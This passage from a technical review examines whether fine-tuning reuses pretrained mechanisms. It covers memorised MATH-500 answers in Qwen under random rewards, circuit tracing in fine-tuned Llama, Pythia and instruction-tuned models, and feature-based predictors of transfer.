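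During training on wrong-answer rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers, given the questions, fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, so the drop on MATH-500 fits memorization better than a general improvement in reasoning, which could also make correct answers more likely.

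### Finding the retrieval step

Yan and colleagues patched the tuned model's activity into the original model at different layers to find where the stored answers enter the computation. Patching the MLP blocks restored more of the tuned model's accuracy than patching the attention heads. The share restored was high from the early layers up to layer 20 of 28, then fell sharply at layer 21.

Patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because earlier layers also gave high recovery. Other tests gave more direct evidence for these layers, including one that compared the suspected leaked questions with questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The directions in which the two groups moved the model's activity differed most at layers 18 to 20, and a linear classifier distinguished the groups best at layer 20.

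Another test, the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if a given layer were its last. On a question whose answer was 4, the MLP block in layer 19 gave an early signal in a successful attempt, and the block in layer 23 then strongly favoured "4". In a failed attempt that ended in "3", later blocks still favoured "4", but the layer 19 signal was weaker. Layers 18 to 20 therefore seem to influence whether the model uses an answer that later layers can supply.

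Yan and colleagues then reset some of the tuned model's MLP blocks to their original weights. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the suspected leaked questions from the MATH-500 and Minerva Math benchmarks.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 50 |
| Tuned | 98 | 88 |
| Tuned, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Tuned, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math, so training had changed something important in those layers. But they couldn't produce the gain alone. When the researchers kept the tuned weights only in layers 18 to 20 and reset all the others, accuracy on Minerva Math was 42 percent, below the original model's 50.

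The original model's 78 percent on MATH-500 is odd, because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. A difference in prompt format may explain this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's original models did much worse on questions in a chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from RLVR only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without that format. Some of the questions counted as leaked may have been ones the model could already answer in a more suitable format.

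### Turning the effect up and down

Yan and colleagues also strengthened and weakened the effect without retraining the model. In each layer they chose ten MLP neurons that were highly active and tended to push the output towards words in the correct answer, then multiplied their activity by a constant. At layer 18, amplifying these neurons raised accuracy on the leaked dataset by 4.4 points, and suppressing them lowered it by 3.8. Some effect in this direction is unsurprising, because the neurons were selected using the correct answers. But the same procedure had no systematic effect on LiveMathBench, which suggests that the neurons do more than push the output towards correct answers in general.

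A more selective version used a classifier at layer 19 to flag prompts that looked leaked, and halved the activity of 50 neurons only for those prompts. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. This is good evidence that some of the new correct answers depended on the mechanism. For the other 109, either the classifier did not flag the question or the model still found the answer. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed the same because the classifier flagged none of its questions, so this result doesn't show that suppressing the neurons there would have been harmless.

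Patching restored almost no accuracy in the Llama and OLMo controls, but these models had gained little from training, so there was little to restore. The controls still show that meaningless rewards do not produce this pattern in every model. Results within the Qwen family were mixed. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5 to 2.6 percent. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, but patching it did not reproduce the pattern.

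### Where training changed the model most

Yan and colleagues report that the weights changed most in layers 21 and 22, just after the layers that trigger retrieval. They think these later layers adapt the network's activity to the new signal. Resetting them did about half as much damage on MATH-500 as resetting layers 18 to 20, so looking for the mechanism where the weights changed most would have led to the less important layers.

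But the evidence for where the changes were largest is indirect. The researchers replaced weight matrices in the tuned model's MLP blocks with uniform or random ones and measured how far its word probabilities shifted, instead of measuring the distance between the old and new weights. The shift can be large for any matrix the model relies on, including one that training barely changed. A mismatch between how much weights change and how important they are would still be unsurprising, since the two are also only weakly linked in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

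### A smaller gain on a clean benchmark

Training on meaningless rewards also slightly raised the score on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had but did not use reliably. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 70 percent in every version of the layer-resetting test, which supports their view that retrieval was not responsible.

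The same training therefore raised the two scores for different reasons. The MATH-500 gain came partly from memorized answers, while the LiveMathBench gain probably came from better use of the model's existing ability.

Minerva Math is harder to classify as contaminated or clean. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated, and scores on it rose a great deal. But when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each of the benchmark's 272 questions, it completed only one. The model could have memorised answers without memorising the exact wording of the questions, or much of the gain could have come from something other than memorisation.

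### Gains that memory does not explain

Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gains on MATH-500. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Training on meaningless rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. When they made the original model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training.

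This is strong evidence that a change of style can produce a large gain, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found Python code in some of the solutions Qwen wrote to truncated questions, so the model may have memorised solutions in that style. Code isn't the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

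Other studies found gains where memorisation is unlikely. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on logic problems built around newly defined operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any of the questions from a partial prompt. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2 to 53.6 percent and that of a Llama model from 60.4 to 69.2 percent. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards work when a model can already solve the task in some of its attempts. On tasks where the models were weak, random rewards usually failed or did harm, while correct rewards still helped.

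In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that memory does not fully explain these gains. They used newly generated arithmetic problems to train saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining. One version started at 13.5 percent accuracy, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of the runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59 and 77.5 percent. The average change also varied erratically across twelve versions from the last stage of pretraining, from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

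Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Accuracy never exceeded 23 percent when the whole prompt was random. The instruction apparently elicited useful behaviour that chance rewards could strengthen. The researchers note that this behaviour could be quite superficial, such as a more reliable way of generating answers.

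These results conflict with an experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who also trained on newly generated arithmetic. In their experiment, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical ability, explained the gains on MATH-500. Their problems took five or ten steps and often had long decimal answers, so they may have been too hard for random rewards to help.

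*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also rejects contamination as the explanation. Random rewards improved a stronger Llama model on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have memorised the benchmark, gained much less. This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen and that contamination doesn't guarantee a large gain. The result is weaker evidence that memory played no part, because the original Llama model and the model that had supplied its training examples both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

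Researchers also disagree about how random rewards can have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a word's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, clipping on average lowers a probability that rises above the upper limit and raises one that falls below the lower limit. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can raise its probability but never lower it. Training therefore favours what the model already tends to write. But Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and could get worse with it.

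### Which mechanism was reused

Memory is therefore not necessary for gains from meaningless rewards, but the interventions by Yan and colleagues are still good evidence that it contributed to Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500. The original model could already retrieve many of the answers, and the tuned model lost accuracy when the researchers disrupted retrieval. Saying that the model reused a pretrained mechanism is correct, but misleading unless the mechanism is identified as retrieval, because stored answers to MATH-500 don't help on a new exam.

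Wu, Wang and colleagues forecast which models would benefit from random rewards using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Qwen's pass@*k* was high on MATH-500, where it had memorised many questions, and on the logic problems, where it showed no sign of memorisation. Random rewards raised accuracy on both, as pass@*k* predicted, but pass@*k* could not distinguish a model that sometimes recalls an answer from one that sometimes works it out. The partial-prompt test gives direct evidence about that difference, and a developer can also run it before training.

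## Language-model circuits traced through fine-tuning

A few studies have measured reuse more directly than those discussed so far. They traced a task's circuit in a pretrained language model and looked for it again after fine-tuning. Two early studies, from 2023 and 2024, concluded that fine-tuning mostly keeps the old mechanism. Later studies found more change, partly because they counted different things.

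### Patching between models

The box-task study by Prakash and colleagues covered three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both tuned on arithmetic, solved 82 percent of the box problems. Vicuna-7B, tuned on user-shared chatbot conversations, solved 67 percent, compared with 66 percent for the original model.

The researchers found the original circuit by path patching, which tests one connection at a time:

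1. Run the model on a box problem, and on a second problem with different objects, box labels and question.
2. Run the first problem again, but replace what one attention head sends to one later part of the model with what it sent in the second problem.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right word changes, as a share of its original value. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a score of −0.25.
4. Keep the heads with the most negative scores, then test the connections that lead into them.

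Working back from the answer in this way produced 90 heads. Dropping those that added little left the circuit of 72.

Prakash and colleagues tested what the heads do by copying their outputs from one prompt to another. They used separate prompts for each possible role, but a single pair can illustrate the method. For example, the first prompt might put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and ask about Box C. The second might put a pot in Box B, a fan in Box X and a hat in Box Z, and ask about Box B. Copying the heads' outputs from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer "pot" if the heads carry the object itself, "cup" if they carry the box label, and "book" if they carry the place in the list.

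All 40 heads in the last group carried information about the object. In the two groups before it, 19 of 27 heads carried information about the place in the list. No group mainly carried information about the label. The same heads had the same roles in all three fine-tuned models. The role of the remaining five heads is unknown.

The last step was the patching between models described earlier. Copying the activity of the heads that fetch the object from the tuned model into the original raised the original to the tuned model's accuracy. Copying the activity of the heads that pass on the object's place also helped, though less. Since the original model could use the tuned model's activity, fine-tuning seems to have left the internal code for objects and places largely unchanged. Where the improvement arose is less clear, because the fetching heads come last and their outputs also reflect any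 improvement in earlier steps.

### Did fine-tuning add heads?

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit again in Goat and FLoat and found 175 heads in each. Of the original 72 heads, 54 reappeared in the same group. They concluded that fine-tuning had kept the mechanism and added components to it.

The evidence for added components is weak. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. The researchers started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for the tuned models, which may explain some of the difference in circuit size. The extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept only Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama and mean-ablated the rest, it solved 77 percent of the problems, 11 points more than the intact model. FLoat's 175 heads gave 69 percent. Both sets outperformed the intact model, so Llama's other heads were apparently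 interfering.

They also tested what the full Goat model depends on by removing one group of heads at a time. Accuracy fell from 82 to 6 percent without the 40 heads that detect the object's place, and to 41 percent without the 68 that fetch the object. The tuned model needed these groups, but only 16 of the 40 heads in the first and 27 of the 68 in the second came from the same groups of the original circuit. The test also had no control that removed equally many heads from outside the circuit. It is stronger evidence that the model depends on the procedure than that it depends on the original heads.

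### Small changes over intact abilities

Jain and colleagues had studied a similar question in 2023 using models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts the letter *a* in a string, using Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*.

In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by the same amount. The model could use this as a shortcut, counting *a*s as before and adding a constant. The table gives its accuracy at counting *b*s, in percent, after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01.

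| Fine-tuning data | Test strings with the shortcut | Test strings without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in every example | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut in no example | 96.3 | 98.8 |

On strings with the shortcut, the two models were almost equally accurate. On other strings, one of them failed almost completely because its answers depended on the number of *a*s. It also kept attending to the *a*s, while the other model had learned to attend to *b*s. This is a clear case of two models fine-tuned from the same starting model reaching nearly equal accuracy on the shortcut strings in different ways.

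The learning rate affected which solutions fine-tuning could reach. At a tenth of the rate, fine-tuning still reached 94 percent accuracy with the shortcut, but only 27 percent when the model had to count *b*s properly. At ten times the rate, fine-tuning damaged the original ability so much that the researchers could not revive it.

Jain and colleagues call a small change on top of an old ability a wrapper. They looked for wrappers in transformers with about 3 million parameters, which had learned to count letters in strings generated by a grammar. They used three tests:

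- **Pruning.** They used gradients to estimate which neurons' removal would most improve the old task, counting *a*s, and set those neurons' weights to zero. After fine-tuning on shortcut data at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back, while accuracy on *b*s fell.
- **Probing.** They trained a linear classifier to read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's internal activity. It usually could, even when the model no longer gave that number as its answer.
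- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the fine-tuned model on the old task again and counted the steps it needed. For comparison, they trained a model on the same task that had previously learned to count only *b*s.

Pruning gives the strongest evidence. Deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create an ability to count *a*s, so most of the old mechanism must still have been there. Fast relearning is less conclusive, since a model could relearn quickly from useful features even if the whole mechanism had not survived. In reverse fine-tuning, the models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in their pretraining tasks, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. The comparison model took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

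A pretrained mechanism can survive fine-tuning without being reused. In the shortcut model, counting *b*s depended on the pretrained ability to count *a*s. If a model had already learned to count *b*s in pretraining, fine-tuning could strengthen that ability and leave the ability to count *a*s unused.

The researchers also tested models with 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Before the retraining, two of the fine-tuned models included twists in 12 percent of their stories, the same as a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, they included twists in 56 and 44 percent, compared with 31 percent for the comparison model. These figures are rough because each probably comes from about 16 stories, since nearly all the percentages in this experiment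 are multiples of one sixteenth. But the fine-tuned models' prediction error on stories with twists fell within 300 steps to a level the comparison model never reached.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slow drift in the model's representations. Its mathematical analysis includes an idealised case in which fine-tuning changes only the final readout, so the model's answers can change while every feature it learned in pretraining stays the same.

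### New connections in arithmetic circuits

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the earlier results might not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on a task it does badly. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem. The table gives its accuracy in percent when they updated all its weights.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
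| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiples | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| Values of linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 |

To trace the circuits, they used EAP-IG, a method that estimates the effect of patching every connection without patching each one separately. It runs the model on a problem and on an altered version, for instance with the plus sign changed to a minus. Each connection's score is

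|(*e*′ − *e*) · *g*|,

where *e* and *e*′ are its activity on the two versions, and *g* is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that activity. The method averages *g* over several points between the two versions. A connection scores highly if its activity changes and the change affects the output. The circuit consists of the top 5 percent of connections.

Wang and colleagues repeated this at successive points in fine-tuning. If a circuit starts with *S* connections and *c*ₜ of them change between points *t* and *t* + 1, the rate of change over *n* intervals is

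(1/*n*) Σ *c*ₜ/*S*.

The researchers calculated the same rate for components. The rate for connections was two to three times as high, and they concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit. The pattern also held in two larger models and under several methods of fine-tuning.

This measure makes connections look less stable in two ways. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so components will tend to appear more stable even if the selection is partly noise. The rate also adds up changes between successive points, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice, even though the final circuit is unchanged.

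A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear what the old circuit was for. The researchers checked that each circuit reproduced most of the model's performance, but before fine-tuning the model got most of the problems wrong, so the old circuit reproduced mostly wrong answers. The comparison is therefore largely between a mechanism that gets arithmetic wrong and one that gets it right. The old circuit could still contain useful steps, such as reading the numbers. To find out, the researchers would have to patch activity between the models or disable the old connections after fine-tuning, as well as count the connections that the two circuits share.

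They did show that the changed connections could help guide training. In a new round of fine-tuning, they gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose five layers at random.

### Base and instruction-tuned models in 2026

Developers usually turn a pretrained, or base, model into an assistant by fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Two recent studies compared such pairs.

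In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the prompt might first mention a slot machine and the number 15 (a low anchor) or 49 (a high anchor). A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs.

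The researchers measured *m*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the anchor's answer. They traced circuits with EAP-IG, again keeping 5 percent of the connections. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from the anchored prompt. The share of the anchor's effect that the circuit accounts for is

(*m* with the circuit kept − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored).

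If *m* is 5 for the control prompt, 1 for the anchored prompt and 4 in the test, the share is 0.75. A share above 1 means the circuit moved *m* past its control value.

In both families, the base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64 to 66 percent of their connections (a Jaccard index of 0.47 to 0.49). The table shows how well each model's own circuit worked and how well the circuit from the other version of the same model worked.

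| Model tested | Anchor | Own circuit | Other version's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.57 |

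The proportion of shared connections was almost constant, but the share of the effect that carried over ranged from 0.17 to 1.86, so overlap poorly predicted whether one model's circuit would work in the other.

The rows for the instruction-tuned models are the most relevant to reuse because they show how the base model's circuit performs after fine-tuning. For high anchors, the base circuit recovered 0.88 in Qwen and 0.57 in Llama. For low anchors, it overshot badly in Qwen and recovered little in Llama, where even the tuned model's own circuit recovered only 0.41. Larger circuits carried over better. When Owusu and colleagues averaged over circuits of all sizes, the other version's circuit scored between 0.90 and 0.99, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random connections. Instruction tuning seems to have kept the broad pathway but changed which of its connections mattered most.

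In a small Llama and a small Qwen, instruction tuning changed which neurons were most relevant to a task much more than it changed those neurons' depth in the network. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) listed the 200 most relevant neurons for each of three tasks, including naming capital cities and matching verbs to subjects. The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model shared only 8.5 to 29 percent of these neurons. In Llama, the last three layers contained an average of 84 percent of the listed neurons before instruction tuning and 85 percent afterwards.

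Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces a circuit's neurons. The overlap figures alone can't establish that, because the lists rank neurons by differences in activity, not by their effect on the answers. A neuron that falls from 190th to 210th place also drops off the list, even if its function hasn't changed.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The arithmetic-tuned box models give different impressions depending on the measure:

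| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Role of each group of heads | Unchanged |
| Accuracy retained with only the old circuit | 88–89% |
| Old heads found again in the same group | 54 of 72, or 75% |
| Jaccard index of the old and new circuits | 0.28 |

The Jaccard index is low mainly because the circuits differ in size. Even if all 72 old heads had reappeared, the index would have been only 72/175, or 0.41. Someone who saw only the index might conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the circuit, although the procedure had not changed. Circuits can also differ by chance, and Li and Subramani found that they vary even between examples of one task in a single model.

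The training data differed too. Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic expressions and Vicuna on conversations, so their training didn't specifically reward a new way of tracking boxes. Wang and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of problems they later tested, though not on the test problems themselves, so fine-tuning directly rewarded changing whatever produced wrong answers. In the counting experiment, the researchers started from the same model both times and varied only whether the examples contained the shortcut, and this was enough to change the mechanism.

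The third difference, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, is how well the base model could already do the task. Llama-7B solved two thirds of the box problems before fine-tuning, so it had a working mechanism to improve, whereas Pythia failed most of the arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning plausibly has to change more when there is less to build on, but low initial accuracy does not always lead to a new mechanism. The model built to count *a*s could not count *b*s at all, yet with the shortcut it did the new task using its old ability.

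Only Jain and colleagues varied the base model's ability while keeping the fine-tuning data and tests the same, and they did so in small models. The box and arithmetic studies differed in the unit counted, the training data and the base model's ability, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Accuracy gains do not sort the studies

Developers could infer the mechanism from the gain in accuracy if a large gain meant a new mechanism and a small one meant reuse. The table orders the cases with a measurable gain.

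| Model and training | Gain in points | Finding about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, conversations | 1 | Old circuit retains 97% of accuracy |
| Goat and FLoat, arithmetic | 16 | Old circuit retains 88–89% |
| Pythia, five mathematics tasks | 56–76 | Many connections change |
| Letter counter, data without the shortcut | 96 | Model learns to count the new letter |
| Letter counter, data with the shortcut | 98 | Model relies on its old way of counting |

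The letter counter's gains are measured on strings with the shortcut. Its accuracy on them would have been zero before fine-tuning, because the number of *a*s never equaled the number of *b*s. The two versions then gained almost equally, one by learning to count the new letter and the other by using its old ability. The largest gain in the table comes from reuse.

Among the ordinary language models, larger gains went with more reported change, but this pattern comes from only two studies, which also differed in their tasks, training data and circuit-tracing methods. The letter counter is a tiny, artificial model, so it can't show how often equal gains come from different mechanisms in practice. It does show that a gain of almost 100 points can occur whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained mechanism or changes it.

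The 2026 comparisons do not fit in the table because neither reports an accuracy gain for the circuits it compared. Instruction tuning made Qwen more susceptible to anchoring, while in Llama it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones. Gupta and colleagues, in the study of misleading hints described earlier, likewise traced a worse bias to heads that were already in place. A pretrained mechanism can therefore explain a change in behaviour even when accuracy does not improve.

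### The missing predictor

To test whether a predictor forecasts reuse, researchers must compute it before fine-tuning and measure the mechanism afterwards. All five circuit studies compared mechanisms in some way, but none tested such a predictor against that comparison. Prakash, Owusu, Herring and their colleagues compared models that had already been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues used circuits to choose which layers to train, but they first needed the circuit from a finished round of fine-tuning.

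In the box task, Vicuna, Goat and FLoat also all started from Llama-7B, so any score computed only from that model and the box problems, including its few-shot accuracy, would be the same for all three. Such a score could not be used to predict that one would stay near 66 percent while the others reached 82, or to detect any difference in their mechanisms. To distinguish them, a predictor would also have to use the fine-tuning data.

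Jain and colleagues came closest to showing how pretraining affects which mechanism a model uses after fine-tuning. In their grammar experiments, they varied how often the pretraining tasks involved counting *b*s, from 0.1 to 30 percent of the time. When counting was rare, the fine-tuned models usually did well only on strings with the shortcut. When it was common, they learned to count *b*s even if most of the fine-tuning examples contained the shortcut, as long as some did not. The frequency of a skill in pretraining therefore helped determine whether fine-tuned models used that skill or relied on the shortcut.

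Developers seldom know that frequency for a particular skill, and the researchers set it themselves instead of estimating it from the model. They also did not test how accurately the frequency predicts the mechanism in new cases. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to use a model's parameters before supervised fine-tuning to predict its mechanisms afterward.

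## Predictors built from a model's internal components

A predictor can forecast fine-tuned accuracy correctly without showing whether the model reuses pretrained mechanisms. An obvious remedy is to build the predictor from the model's internal components. LogME and similar scores already use a network's features, but only to measure how well those features fit the new labels. Some newer measures forecast performance from particular features or connections. Whether these measures also track reuse depends on what they count and what researchers check them against.

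### Forecasting which features will change

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the SAE-based Transferability Score, which is meant to predict how much fine-tuning on one kind of data will change a language model's accuracy in other subjects. The score uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that make a model's internal activity easier to read.

At each word, a layer of a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers, *z*. A single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a longer one, *h*, and then tries to recover *z* from it:

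*h* = max(0, *Ez* − *b*)

*ẑ* = *Dh* + *c*.

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the error ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² small. A penalty on the total activity in *h* keeps most of its entries at zero. Researchers call the entries of *h* features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as mathematical definitions. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had 28,672 features.

The score takes two steps, both of which use only the model before fine-tuning:

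1. **Find the features that fine-tuning is likely to change.** Run the model on questions from the fine-tuning data, with and without two worked solutions in the prompt. The shift of feature *j* is the average of (*h*ⱼ with solutions − *h*ⱼ without)². Keep the 100 features with the largest shifts.
2. **Measure how much another subject involves those features.** The activity version of the score adds up their average activity on the subject's questions. The prompting version repeats the comparison in step 1 with five worked answers from the subject, and adds up the squared changes.

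The first step assumes that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a model in similar ways. This assumption would also help justify using few-shot accuracy as a predictor.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems, then measured how much the models' accuracy changed in the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the score and the size of the change.

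| Version of the score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Prompting | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The paper's summary reports correlations above 0.7, which holds for every entry except the activity version for Gemma. The prompting version also reached 0.77 when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on code and 0.71 when they fine-tuned it on health conversations. Simpler measures did far worse. For Qwen, the similarity between a subject's questions and the mathematics data had a correlation of 0.11 with the changes.

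The score can predict the size of a change in accuracy but not its direction, because both versions add up quantities that are never negative. Accuracy fell in nearly every subject in these experiments, including all 14 for Llama, so the direction hardly varied. But even within one subject, a large shift in the relevant features can accompany a gain or a loss. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 6.6 points higher on a separate mathematics benchmark but 2.9 points lower on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

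The correlations are also less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. They appear to have used four of each. With eight subjects, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.96. A single subject can also have a large influence. Engineering fell the most in all three models, and in Gemma it accounts for 78 percent of the variation in the size of the changes across all 14 subjects.

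### Why a shifted feature is not a reused mechanism

Zhang and colleagues also checked the first step against feature shifts inside the fine-tuned model, which is rare in studies of predictors. In Qwen, 57 of the 100 features that shifted most when they added worked mathematics solutions were also among the 100 that shifted most in fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for code and 57 for health. Two random sets of 100 features would share fewer than one on average. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast an internal effect of fine-tuning, at least in this model.

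But they forecast change, and reuse means that something stays the same. If fine-tuning left a mechanism intact and the model relied on it heavily, its features might not shift at all, and the first step would leave them out. A large shift also doesn't show whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a feature. If one feature's activity rises from 0.5 to 2 on every question and another's falls from 2 to 0.5, both have a shift of 2.25.

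A feature is also only part of a mechanism. It describes what a layer represents, while a mechanism includes the steps that produce and use that representation. Two models could both have a feature for prime numbers but use it differently.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that accuracy in mathematics depends on the features that shifted most. Accuracy dropped quickly when they set those features to zero, whereas zeroing random features did little harm. The contrast is partly due to choosing the control features at random, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. A fairer control would use random features that are as active on mathematics problems as the shifted ones. To test for reuse, the researchers would also have to show that the shifted features have the same function before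 and after fine-tuning.

In another experiment, they froze the whole model and trained only new connections leading out of the selected features, at five layers. With 3,000 features per layer, accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.7 to 76.9 percent, while with random features it fell to 74.0 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.3 percent. The selected features can therefore support about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning when the model has to use them, but ordinary fine-tuning may use them differently or hardly at all.

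The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained Qwen with GRPO on mathematics problems, the score correlated only weakly with the changes in other subjects. The features that shifted in prompting also overlapped much less with those that shifted in training. When the researchers replaced the forecast features with the ones that had shifted during training, the correlation became strong. The second step therefore still worked, but it needed information available only after training.

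### When two tasks share components

Researchers can also look for the components a task uses by tracing connections inside the model. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on one task helps with another when both tasks rely on the same parts of a model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging whether reviews are positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

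To find the important connections, they used edge attribution patching (EAP), the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on. Like EAP-IG, EAP multiplies the gradient by the change in a connection's activity between a normal and a corrupted input, but it takes the gradient only from the normal run. When the input is a review, the corrupted version hides the words that express an opinion.

If the gradient of the model's performance with respect to a connection's activity is 0.5, and corrupting the input lowers that activity by 2, EAP estimates that patching the connection would lower performance by 1. This assumes that performance changes linearly with activity, so the estimate can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points to reduce this error.

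Li, Sen and colleagues kept the top 400 connections for each task and checked them by actually patching them. On three of the datasets, this cut the models' performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random connections. EAP therefore found connections that matter more than most, although much of the damage may come from disturbing so many at once.

They then fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on a dataset for a different task, such as reviews followed by translation. There are 24 such pairs. Performance on the second dataset nearly always fell, and the paper reports that it fell more when the two tasks shared more of their top connections. Its published results for the individual pairs support this clearly in only one model:

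| Model | Share of connections in common | Correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 28–42% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20–35% | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 Small | 31–43% | −0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4–47% | −0.28 |

With 24 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but that threshold is too lenient here because the pairs reuse the same six datasets. Llama-2-7B had by far the widest range of overlap, which should have made a real relationship easiest to see, but its correlation was negative. After fine-tuning on one question-answering dataset, it lost 88 percent of its performance on the translation dataset, which had the least overlap, and 2 percent on the review dataset, which had the most.

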